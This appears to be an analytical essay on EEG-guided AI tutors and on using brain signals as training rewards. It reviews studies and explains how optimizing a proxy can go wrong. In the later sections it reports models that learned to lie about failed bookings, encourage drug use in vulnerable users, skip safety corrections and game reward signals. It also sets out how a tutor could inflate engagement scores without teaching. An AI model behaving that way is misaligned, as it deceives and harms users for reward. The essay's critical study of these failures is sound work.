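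It is also unclear whether the brain signal caused the rise in engagement. The ordinary chatbot's prompt was a few sentences asking for clear and engaging explanations. NeuroChat's prompt was about a page long and included instructions to use analogies, ask questions, offer encouragement and have students explain ideas in their own words. A model with that prompt might have held people's attention just as well without EEG. The robot and scarf studies each had a random condition to deal with this problem. The equivalent for NeuroChat would be the same prompt with random scores or scores from another participant.

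### Three ways to study nuclear safety

A later study from the same laboratory, *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, compared engagement with learning more directly. Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes taught 50 people nuclear safety protocols, a subject they chose because participants were unlikely to know anything about it. Everyone wore a Muse headband. They watched an instructional video, took a test, practised with one of three AI systems, and took another test immediately after.

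One system was an unrestricted chatbot like ChatGPT. Another was a "Socratic" chatbot, which gave hints but never final answers. The third adjusted the difficulty of its material according to the learner's EEG engagement, without holding a conversation.

The EEG-adaptive system produced significantly higher engagement scores (*p* = .018), but the unrestricted chatbot produced larger learning gains than either of the other designs (*p* < .03). The average gains differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations (*d* > 0.80), which researchers usually call a large effect. A company that chose among these designs by the headband's engagement score would have picked the adaptive system, even though students learned more with the unrestricted chatbot.

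Clin Deffarges and colleagues warn against taking this result as evidence in favor of unrestricted chatbots. Most people who used one just got answers from it, and the researchers attribute its success to the test coming straight after practice. Someone who has just read an answer may well remember it ten minutes later but forget it within a week. Users of the Socratic chatbot began by reasoning through its hints but gradually disengaged.

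The study compared the headband measure and the immediate test only with each other, and both are proxies for lasting knowledge. If a test some weeks later had reversed the ranking of the designs, the immediate test would have been misleading and the headband might have pointed to the better design.

The experiment also can't isolate what the EEG contributed. Unlike the chatbots, the adaptive system used brain signals and had no conversation, and answering questions of changing difficulty may raise engagement scores more than reading a chat does. A version that adjusted difficulty based on the learner's answers instead of EEG would have been a closer comparison.

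### Less effort for the same score

*Enhancing learning experiences* describes a system that adapts the speed of learning to workload measured by EEG, and calls research on brain-computer interfaces in education "limited and inconsistent". Another controlled experiment shows why the choice of goal affects what counts as success.

Sollazzo (2025), in *Learning in the Loop*, randomly assigned 51 people to three versions of an online learning task about constellations. One group had an ordinary version, and another had an external incentive to do well. For the third, a 32-electrode EEG system estimated task load, the mental effort the task required, and the program used the estimate to try to keep each learner in the best state for learning. This goal is much closer to keeping task load within a range than to maximizing it.

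The neuroadaptive group scored about as well as the ordinary group but had significantly lower task load. Sollazzo interprets this as more efficient use of mental resources. If learners did reach the same result with less effort, they benefited in a way that test scores don't measure, and might, for example, be less tired by the end of a school day.

Lower load is not always good for learning, though. Productive failure relies on students struggling first, so a system that removed the struggle could also remove the benefit. Learners with the incentive did better in the later blocks of the task, and an incentive can be offered without recording brain signals.

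### Why higher engagement did not bring better scores

| Study | What the brain signal controlled | EEG result | Result on the immediate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szafir and Mutlu | A robot's voice and gestures | No significant decline after cues | Better than no cues; not significantly better than random cues |
| Kosmyna and Maes | Vibrations in a scarf | Higher engagement | Higher average than with random or no vibrations |
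| Baradari and colleagues | A chatbot's replies | Slightly higher engagement | No significant difference |
| Clin Deffarges and colleagues | The difficulty of the material | Higher engagement | Smaller gain than with an unrestricted chatbot |
| Sollazzo | An online learning task | Lower task load | About the same as the ordinary version |

NeuroChat's result is only weak evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for learning. The engagement effect was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. If engagement and learning have a correlation of 0.3, and raising engagement improves learning by as much as that correlation predicts, the expected improvement in learning would be about 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly two thousand people, even if each of them used both chatbots. A study of 24 people would probably find no difference in learning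 whether engagement was a useless proxy or a reasonably good one.

The nuclear safety study is stronger evidence against using engagement as a proxy for learning, because engagement scores were highest with one design and learning gains with another, and the difference in learning was large. However, the study measured learning with an immediate test of mostly factual knowledge.

Baradari and colleagues suggest that a single 20-minute session may be too short for engagement to affect learning, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the robot's tale lasted ten minutes and one of the AttentivU lectures eleven. Students who enjoy a tutor may also come back to it, and the benefit would then build up over months. Baradari and colleagues cite a vocabulary study in which AI-personalized material raised motivation without raising short-term scores, and they hope that such effects compound.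 Longer studies could also weaken the case for these tutors. Adusumilli and colleagues want them partly to find out whether gains in engagement last after the novelty wears off.

The tests may also have measured the wrong kind of learning. NeuroChat's quiz asked for facts, such as how many fingers a *T. rex* had on each hand, while its supporters might expect it to help more with understanding or curiosity. The essays were meant to test some of this, but many participants just restated facts, and the marking scheme gave structure, style, and spelling and grammar together more weight than content. A better test might find a benefit, but none of these studies has yet shown that a tutor guided by brain signals improves deeper understanding.

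Lapses in attention may harm learning less in a chat than in a lecture, which would also explain much of the pattern in the table. A robot's story or a video lecture keeps going when a listener drifts off, so the listener misses content, which a well-timed warning can prevent. A chatbot's text stays on the screen, and a student who loses focus can reread it. Raising attention would then help less in a chat, and the same EEG score could be a useful guide for a lecture but a poor one for a chatbot, even if the headband worked perfectly. Nobody has yet tested this by giving people the same lesson as a video and as text, with and without the scarf.

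## Brain signals as the reward for training a model

NeuroChat's engagement score affects only the current conversation. Training the language model with the score as a reward would change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If students' scores tended to rise after replies that ended on a cliffhanger, the trained model would write more cliffhangers for all students, including those who have never worn a headband.

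Training on brain signals could be useful, because recordings from a few hundred volunteers could improve a tutor that millions of people use. It would also spread mistakes further, since any behavior the tutor learns in training affects everyone who uses it. If those users don't wear EEG headbands, nobody can check whether the behavior still raises the signal.

### Training a music model on alpha waves

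A 2026 study of computer-generated music shows each step of such training. Neupane, Maharjan and colleagues, in *Brainwave Entrainment via Generative Audio Models*, worked with MusicGen, a model that composes music from a text description. They wanted its music to raise alpha power (here 8–13 Hz), which they treat as a sign of relaxation. A tutor that sought engagement would want less alpha, since alpha lowers the engagement index, but its developers could follow the same steps:

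1. The researchers recorded 49 people in classrooms, offices and homes, using a headband with one electrode at the front of the head. Each session began with eyes closed and no music, and then the person listened to music from a set of 43 tracks.
2. They scored each session as *r* = (alpha during music − alpha at baseline) / alpha at baseline. A rise from 10 to 12 gives a score of 0.2.
3. They cut each track into 20 to 25 clips of seven seconds and gave every clip the score of the whole session.
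4. They trained a reward model to predict which of two clips had the higher score.
5. They had MusicGen compose clips of about five seconds. When the reward model scored a clip above the recent average, reinforcement learning made similar clips more likely.

In the fifth step, the reward model replaces all 49 listeners. During this training, the predicted reward rose from about −3 to 9.

But the reward model was weak. Training minimized the loss −log σ(*r*winner − *r*loser), where σ turns the difference between two predicted scores into a probability. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. On clips held back from training, the loss fell to 0.56, equivalent to giving the correct clip a probability of about 57%. Neupane and colleagues attribute the weak result to having only 43 distinct scores. With 49 sessions and 43 tracks, most tracks also seem to have had a single listener, so a high score could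 reflect a relaxed person instead of relaxing music.

The rise in score from −3 to 9 is also hard to interpret. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score doesn't correspond to an amount of alpha. Taken literally, a difference of 12 means odds of about 160,000 to 1 that a clip from the end of training raises alpha more than one from the start. Such extreme odds are unjustified, because the reward model did only a little better than guessing on held-out clips. The training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original MusicGen. Developers often add such a penalty to keep a model's output within the range where the reward model is reliable.

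Alpha fell below the baseline when people listened to music from either the trained or the untrained model. It fell less with the trained model, but the difference was not significant (one-tailed *p* = .381). The fall may come from the choice of baseline, because closing the eyes raises alpha and people may have opened them for the music.

Neupane and colleagues call the validation sample small but do not give its size. Their *t* value of 0.32 and their *p* value fit a test with roughly four to eight degrees of freedom, which would mean at most nine recordings in the smaller group. Even with nine in each group, the test would reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.2 standard deviations. We therefore can't tell from this study whether MusicGen learned to produce sounds that score well with the reward model but do nothing for listeners, or whether its music raised alpha a little and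 the test was too weak to show it.

The same approach has worked with users' explicit choices. *MusicRL* (2024) trained a reward model on choices between pieces of music, and people preferred the resulting music to the base model's 74% of the time.

### What decoders can detect

Alpha power is a crude reward. A developer could instead use a decoder, a program that uses brain signals to estimate a mental state such as satisfaction.

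*Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used a decoder's output to train a language model. The study used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The decoder received both the words and the EEG, and predicted which of two sentences was more positive. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% with the words alone and 75.4% when random noise replaced the EEG. The EEG helped, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text.

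They then trained GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, on the decoder's choices. The model wrote more positive reviews and did about as well as a version trained on human ratings. But the decoder had learned from the sentences' sentiment labels, so it would not count a reader who enjoyed a harsh review as preferring it. The training also made the model positive where that made little sense. Given the start of a negative review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", the trained model finished the question, answered "Absolutely!" and then praised a team's players.

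A developer who already has a good reward model may gain little from adding EEG. For *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, 21 people compared pairs of replies from a model that handles images and text. Ordinary reward models did not perform better when their EEG was added, although real EEG did better than noise.

A decoder may also detect how strongly someone reacts without detecting whether the reaction is positive or negative. In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), 13 people read statements one word at a time while wearing 64 electrodes. A decoder distinguished morally charged words from neutral ones with 78% accuracy, and factual errors from correct statements with 66%. It could not distinguish statements the readers agreed with from those they disagreed with. A chatbot rewarded for evoking the brain response to morally charged words would learn to be provocative.

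*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy for satisfaction itself. Ten people, recorded with 64-channel EEG, each judged 130 computer-generated images, and the best decoder correctly identified whether they were satisfied 80.68% of the time. The researchers excluded trials in which a person gave two different ratings to the same image. This makes the labels cleaner, but a tutor would have to deal with students who are undecided. The participants also knew they had to judge each image, while a student reading an explanation is mostly trying to understand it.

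Zhang and colleagues used the signal to decide when to redo an image, not to train the image generators. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, another model produced a critique of the image and a revised prompt, which the generator used to make a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But the comparison was with the first attempt, so the extra attempts and better prompts could explain much of the improvement.

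Decoders also perform worse on people whose data they were not trained on. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used fNIRS, which measures changes in the brain's blood flow with infrared light, to record 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two simple video games. A decoder classified the play as good or poor from their brain signals. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 67%. For new people, the score fell to 44–54%, where chance was 50%. Training on some of the new person's data raised it to 52–57%.

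Santaniello and colleagues have not yet trained any program on these signals. Their results suggest that a tutor would need a calibration session with each student, and that a reward model built from one group of students might be nearly useless for another.

### A decoder that is wrong one time in five

An accuracy of 80% sounds high enough for a reward, and it can be. What matters is whether the errors are random.

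Suppose reply A satisfies 70% of students and reply B satisfies 50%. If the decoder is wrong one time in five whatever the reply, it labels 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of students "satisfied" with A, and 50% with B. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but A still scores higher. Training would need about three times as many readings to detect the smaller gap, so random errors slow it down but don't change which reply earns more reward on average.

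Now suppose the decoder is wrong only 10% of the time with A. With B, it still misses 10% of satisfied students, but it also classifies half the unsatisfied ones as satisfied, perhaps because B makes them frown at the screen. Its error rate for B is then 30%. If the two replies are equally common, the decoder's overall accuracy is still 80%, but B now gets the higher reward.

| Invented case | Really satisfied | Decoded, random errors | Decoded, errors concentrated on B |
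|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| Reply B | 50% | 50% | 70% |

More data would not help in the second case, because it would only strengthen the apparent evidence that B is better. Reinforcement learning also makes this kind of error more likely to matter, because it reinforces any replies that the decoder consistently overrates.

With cheaper equipment, even random errors can greatly increase the number of readings needed. The classifier that Adusumilli and colleagues tested on a consumer headset was right only 56% of the time. At that accuracy, the gap between A and B would shrink to 2.4 points, and detecting it would take about 75 times as many readings as with a perfect decoder.

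Developers can limit the damage by combining the brain signal with a more reliable reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, did this with a simulated robot arm that had to move an object around obstacles. At each step, the reward was

*r*total = *r*task + *w*(0.5 − *p*),

where *r*task rewards success and penalizes collisions, *p* is the decoder's estimate that a human observer would see the last action as a mistake, and *w* is the weight of the brain signal. With no brain signal, the robot succeeded in 22% of attempts. With *w* = 0.3 it succeeded in 37%, but with *w* = 0.5 in only 14%.

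Kim and colleagues suggest that the large weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the robot too cautious. At *w* = 0.5 the robot averaged the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. A tutor that avoided anything a student's brain registers as an error might also avoid difficult material. However, the robot results varied a lot around these averages, and the EEG came from people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment.

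### The case for an involuntary reward

Reinforcement Learning from Brain Feedback, a proposal from 2026, would use decoded EEG to train language models. Its proposers argue that ordinary preference ratings teach a model what to say but not how its words affect the listener. EEG gives several readings per second, so it could show which part of a reply lost someone. (The name resembles that of earlier work by Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, which uses live brain scans to search for stimuli, much as *MindPilot* uses EEG to find images that steer brain activity.)

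Developers would first train the model on examples, then calibrate a program that predicts the listener's mental state, and finally apply reinforcement learning. The reward would have three parts: prediction accuracy, "cognitive resonance" and the goals of the application. For a tutor, the third part could be a test score.

Including a test score in the reward would not guarantee that the tutor teaches well. Suppose the reward is the average of its three parts, with the test score last, and that a hard exercise scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8 while a gripping story scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4. The story gets the higher reward, 0.67 compared with 0.60, although the exercise has twice the effect on the test.

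The proposal describes decoded EEG as a "continuous, involuntary, noisy" source of reward and treats the fact that it is involuntary as an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) makes a similar case for the brain's automatic response to errors, which people produce without stopping what they are doing. People who rate replies by hand get tired and may give the answer they think the researchers want.

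But a student's reaction to an exercise can differ from her judgment of it. She may feel frustrated and still think, on reflection, that the exercise was worth doing. She can take both into account when she rates it herself, but if the tutor reads her brain signals instead, it records the frustration and she can't correct it. Involuntary signals can also be faked, since a tense jaw can raise an engagement score.

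The proposers hope that a model trained this way will keep its communication skills when its users no longer wear EEG equipment. They have built a platform called Isaac for experiments and outlined how to test this central claim, which is still a hypothesis. They also expect real conversations to supply recordings for training better decoders.

They themselves raise the question of where empathic computing ends and persuasive computing begins. The reward does little to settle this, because an explanation might hold a student's attention by being clear or by alarming her, and the EEG could look much the same. A model that predicts her reactions accurately will be better at both clarifying and alarming.

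### Tutors already trained by reinforcement learning

Searches of recent work on EEG rewards and on tutors trained by reinforcement learning found no published tutor whose weights were trained on learners' EEG. One may exist, but such tutors would be rare because collecting the EEG would take so long. A recent training set for maths tutors has 8,671 problems. If a student wearing a headband spent 20 minutes on each, one pass through the set would take about 2,900 hours, and reinforcement learning usually needs several attempts at each problem.

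Developers therefore mostly use simulated students. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the reward combines the simulated student's success on the problem with other models' ratings of the teaching. The developers expect a tutor rewarded for success alone to give away many answers. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) combines a prediction of whether the student's next answer will be correct with a rating of the teaching, and calls for work with real students. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards both teaching quality and correctness, and uses a simulator that can imitate students with different abilities and misconceptions.

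These rewards have weaknesses too. *StudentSim* points out that a reward from a language model merely told to act like a student is only as good as the model's imitation of one. The rewards still measure something closer to learning than an EEG score does, though even that may not be enough.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, took particular care to reward learning. They developed the set of 8,671 problems, each paired with a variant that uses different numbers or a different story. A simulated student tries the variant 16 times before any tutoring. The tutor then discusses the original problem with the student for up to 22 turns. Afterwards the student tries the variant another 16 times, and can see its own side of the conversation but none of the tutor's words. The main part of the reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved,

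gain = (after − before) / (1 − before),

so a student who goes from 40% correct to 70% has a gain of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Giving away the answer should not help under these rules, because the test uses a different problem and the student can't see the tutor's words while taking it. But when Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on this reward alone, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated gain. They conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned", and they had to add a penalty for giving away solutions or saying anything false.

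Their full method also trained the model out of gradually withdrawing help and letting the student work alone. The benefit of doing this comes after the conversation ends, so the reward did not capture it. An EEG reward measured while a student reads a single reply would cover an even shorter period.

The best evidence from real students comes from a system that did not change the chatbot's weights. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analyzed results for 770 students. All students used the same chatbot. For half of them, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem, using signals such as how many serious attempts a student needed and the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot. The others got a fixed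 sequence from easy to hard. Students whose problems were chosen by the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, which Chung and colleagues say may equal six to nine months of schooling by some estimates.

Their analysis suggests that the students learned more because they were more engaged. This supports the idea behind neuroadaptive tutors, that engagement can lead to learning, although the researchers did not vary engagement independently of the problems. But the algorithm's goal was mastery of the material, and engagement rose as a side effect. An algorithm with engagement as its goal would not necessarily choose the same problems.

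## How a tutor could raise the signal without teaching

An engagement score can rise for many reasons, and only some of them help a student learn. We can treat the measured score as a sum:

score = useful attention + other brain activity + direct responses to sights and sounds + artifacts + decoder error.

Useful attention is directed at the material and helps the student learn it. NeuroChat's index is a ratio of frequency bands, so it is not strictly a sum of its parts, but a sum is a fair approximation for small changes. A tutor trained on the total gets the same reward for a rise of 0.1 in any of the five parts.

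Surprise, confusion and alarm all raise the EEG engagement score, whether or not they help the student learn. A surprising fact may help by making the student curious. But a history tutor could also raise the score by contradicting its last reply, skipping a step in an explanation or dwelling on massacres.

Pictures and sounds can change a student's EEG without requiring much thought. The brain's visual areas respond to a flickering light at the rate of the flicker, so a diagram that flickers 15 times a second could add power at 15 Hz, inside NeuroChat's beta band. *MindPilot* cites earlier work that used flickering images to alter people's EEG. The response to flicker is strongest at the back of the head, so NeuroChat's headband would pick up less of it than a full cap.

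Artifacts can come from the lesson as well as from the student's own habits. A joke may make her smile, and a confusing sentence may make her frown. Both tense the facial muscles, which adds beta power and so raises the score. Dense text may also raise it by making her blink less.

The most direct way for a tutor to raise the signal is to exploit the decoder's errors, because the tutor doesn't need to affect the student at all. Harada and Oseki's decoder got most of its accuracy from the words on the page rather than the EEG. A tutor rewarded by such a decoder could increase its reward by choosing words the decoder associates with satisfaction, regardless of the reader's brain activity.

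NeuroChat's score covers only the last fifteen seconds of reading, so a tutor trained on it could also write a dull page with a startling last line, and the dull part wouldn't lower the score.

A tutor can do all of this without intending to deceive anyone. If replies that happen to include a startling claim score highest, the tutor will routinely make startling claims after thousands of rounds of training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent for this reason. A system has an incentive for any behavior that raises its reward in training, but it has intent only if it reasons or plans about how the behavior serves its objective. An incentive does not guarantee the behavior, since a system with too little data or training may never find it. The paper also stresses that designers remain responsible for what their systems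 do.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four, which often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Anyone who picks the replies with the highest scores also picks the ones that got lucky readings. Suppose that replies differ in useful attention with a standard deviation of 1, and that random noise in the readings has a standard deviation of 2. On average, useful attention then accounts for only

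1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

of a reply's lead. A geometry explanation that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 0.8 points better than average. The tutor still does better than if it picked at random, but developers who believe the scores will overestimate how good its favorite explanations are.

In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not outside it. An algebra tutor's records might show that students learn more as their scores rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If the tutor pushes scores to 0.95 by setting problems that are far too hard, the students may work hard and learn nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge in a storm stronger than it was built to measure. NeuroChat's formula has a similar limit. A score above 1 means the index is higher than any the student produced in the calibration game, and tense muscles may be a more likely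 cause than extraordinary concentration.

A proxy can also correlate with a goal because both have the same cause. A student who is curious about dinosaurs may have higher engagement scores and remember more. If a tutor adds roaring sound effects, her score may rise while her curiosity stays the same, so she learns no more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of this causal failure in language models, where informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may then favor length, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better.

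Adversarial failure involves another party with its own goals. If a school district paid for tutoring software according to average engagement scores, a company could raise the scores by making the calibration game easier, without changing the lessons. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Students could also raise their scores by tensing their muscles, as some people in neurofeedback studies have done.

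### A choice among three replies

In an invented example, a tutor can answer a question with a practice problem, a lively anecdote or a confusing passage. Each reply has a known effect on a later test and on the engagement score. The reward is the rise in the engagement score plus *w* times the test points gained, so *w* sets how much the test counts.

| Reply | Test points | Engagement score | Reward if *w* = 0 | Reward if *w* = 0.02 | Reward if *w* = 0.10 |
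|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problem | +3 | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Lively anecdote | +1 | +0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Confusing passage | 0 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A tutor rewarded only for the score picks the confusing passage, which teaches nothing. It picks the practice problem instead when 0.05 + 3*w* is greater than 0.20, or *w* is greater than 0.05. It never picks the anecdote, because at any weight where the anecdote ranks above the passage, the practice problem ranks higher still.

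That threshold holds only for these three replies. If training found a passage confusing enough to raise the score by 0.50, the practice problem would need a weight above 0.15 to outscore it. Because training searches for high-scoring replies, a weight that looks safe at the start may be too low by the end. Limiting the score would help. If no reply could add more than 1 to it, a weight above about 0.32 would keep this practice problem ahead of every reply that teaches nothing. But the brain signal would then have little effect on what the tutor does, and the developer might reasonably ask whether the headband is worth using.

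A tutor can also game the test points. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes a tutor that leads groups of medical students through a diagnosis by asking questions. When the reward emphasized whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it early. When the reward emphasized friendliness, the tutor sometimes softened or skipped its corrections, even after a student proposed something dangerous. The final version combined teaching incentives with hard safety limits. Vetoes for crossing those limits fell from 8–12% in early training to below 2%.

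Another approach is to restrict what the tutor may do. *MC-CPO* keeps engagement as the reward but makes a topic available only when the student's estimated mastery of every prerequisite has passed a threshold. It also limits how much the tutor can repeat material without progress, fall back on easy encouragement, or raise engagement without learning. On data from the two learning platforms, it raised the average gain in estimated mastery by 18.3% and 54.0% over the alternatives. A method that only adjusted the reward did not clearly beat plain engagement training. These results come from simulations and old records, not live lessons.

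Such a rule would block the confusing passage if the confusion came from calculus the student had not learned. But a badly written passage on a permitted topic would pass the prerequisite check, so the other limits would have to block it.

### What happens when systems optimize for human reactions

With no published tutor trained on learners' EEG to examine, the evidence has to come from systems that share some of its features.

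NeuroChat's pilot testing is the closest evidence to tutoring, and the weakest. A prompt to optimize for engagement led to casual, upbeat replies, but this involved no training, and Baradari and colleagues do not report whether those replies raised the engagement scores. The pilot therefore shows only how a language model responds when asked for "engagement". That is still useful because training would start from the replies the model already tends to give.

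Other instructions have brought out worse behavior. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to pursue goals such as keeping the user talking or making the user more dependent. The models used emotional control strategies that weakened users' resistance. This behavior also came from a prompt, not training, and the goals were more openly manipulative than any tutoring company would write down.

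*MindPilot* (2026) did optimize for EEG, using images instead of lessons. It starts from a target pattern of brain activity, shows an image, compares the resulting EEG with the target, and uses the comparison to choose or generate the next image. Formally, it looks for the image *u* that maximizes

sim(*f*(*g*(*u*)), *y*target),

where *g* turns an image into an EEG response, *f* extracts features from the response, and sim measures how close they are to the target features *y*target.

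In most of the experiments, *g* was a program that predicted EEG from images, not a person. Its predictions correlated with real recordings at about 0.33 on average, while even an ideal program might reach only about 0.39. The method worked well on these simulated brains, raising average similarity to the target from 0.60 for random images to 0.85 for the best ones it found.

The human results are more limited. Ten people each memorized a target image and then viewed a series of images that the system adjusted using their live EEG. Over ten steps, they rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. Similarity scores computed from EEG also correlated with their ratings, but that analysis left out four of the ten people because of poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for excluding them. In a separate task, people's average rating of how happy the images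 made them feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That task used the ratings themselves as feedback, so it provides no evidence about optimizing for EEG.

*MindPilot* suggests that live EEG can steer a program toward a particular kind of image. Finding images like the target was the aim, so this was not gaming. But *MindPilot* also warns that quite different images can evoke similar EEG. A tutor trying to produce the brain pattern of an absorbed student might therefore do so without an absorbing lesson. Success with a simulated listener may also not carry over to people, since the music model trained to raise alpha power showed no detectable effect on real listeners.

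Evidence about what training does to a chatbot has to come from studies that don't use brain signals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

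The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from details in the conversation and behaved badly only with them. Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's results on standard tests without changing its behavior much.

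Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behavior, so their results show what training can do when such users exist, not how common they are. But a tutor with access to EEG would have more information about each person than their chatbot had. If frightening stories raised the scores of 20 students in a group of 1,000 by 0.3 each, a tutor that told such stories only to those 20 would raise the group's average by just 0.006, and a developer who looked at averages would probably miss it.

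Later work at Meta did involve real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users would give a message from the company's chatbot a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. They combined this model with rewards for helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1 on the predicted reactions, real ones rose by 9.7%. With a weight of 0.3, they rose by 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages.

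The chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly", much like NeuroChat's early replies. It also said goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the higher weight, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. For a tutor, losing the follow-up questions could matter more than the goodbyes, because a tutor uses them to find out what a student has understood.

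This is better evidence than the simulations, because the reactions were real and each version of the chatbot answered at least a million prompts. The problem was also milder. Han and colleagues describe a change of personality and some silly habits, not lies or encouragement of drug use, although they did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. The reward model had seemed trustworthy beforehand, because its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in real reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on Love reactions. A proxy can be very accurate for ordinary replies and still produce odd behavior once a chatbot is trained on it.

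### Training against a simulated brain

Recording thousands of students is expensive, so a developer might prefer to train a tutor against a program that predicts brain responses. One of the largest such programs is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) at Meta present in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. It predicts the fMRI response to a video, a sound recording or a text. fMRI tracks changes in blood flow, which are slower than the electrical activity that EEG records. The predicted response to a briefly shown image peaks about five seconds after the image.

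The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people, most of whom they kept for testing. TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' own recordings did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its predictions correlated with the group average at almost 0.4, about twice the correlation for a typical person's recording. Further training on up to an hour of one person's recordings improved its predictions for that person.

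Anyone can download the model, so a developer could use it to score millions of draft lessons without recording any students. But it predicts how brains respond to a lesson, not what people learn from it. Even inferring interest from the predicted response is doubtful.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, tested that step with an earlier version of the model. They ran it on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and reduced its predictions to one number per second,

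*e* = √(average of *P*²),

where *P* is the predicted response at each of 20,484 points on the brain's surface. Squaring makes a strong decrease count as much as a strong increase. They then compared this curve with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most.

People often replay the openings of videos, so the researchers adjusted for position in the video. The average correlation was then 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Loudness alone did about as well, at 0.040. The data are consistent with a small real relationship, but a correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely. Looking only at brain regions linked to value or attention did not help.

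Sahu and Pandey also tried a more flexible method, training a second program to predict replays from the whole predicted brain response. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays, but so did those of a program that ignored the brain response and always predicted the typical replay curve. The method had learned that viewers tend to replay certain parts of any video. A developer who skipped that comparison could have taken the 0.47 as a reason to train a tutor on a worthless reward.

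Sahu and Pandey think the averaging that makes these models accurate also removes information needed to predict behavior. A model trained to predict the typical response averages out differences between people, and those differences may determine who wants to watch a moment again. Replays are also an imperfect measure of learning, since people replay a joke because they liked it and a recipe step because they missed it. In this test, the model covers only the brain's surface, leaving out deeper regions that respond to reward. TRIBE v2 might do better, but a developer would need to show that before using it as a reward.

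Simulated learners can work when they simulate the right thing. *StudentSim* trained its chess student to make the moves that real students make. On all three qualities the study measured, people rated the resulting tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The simulated student's moves are much more closely connected to chess skill than a predicted brain response is to learning history.

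### Would noise and weak control prevent gaming?

A skeptic could reply that EEG is too poor a signal to game. Headband readings are so noisy that a tutor would struggle to discover which replies raise the score, and NeuroChat changed engagement by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Carroll and colleagues partly support the second point, noting that systems with little influence over people have little incentive to change them.

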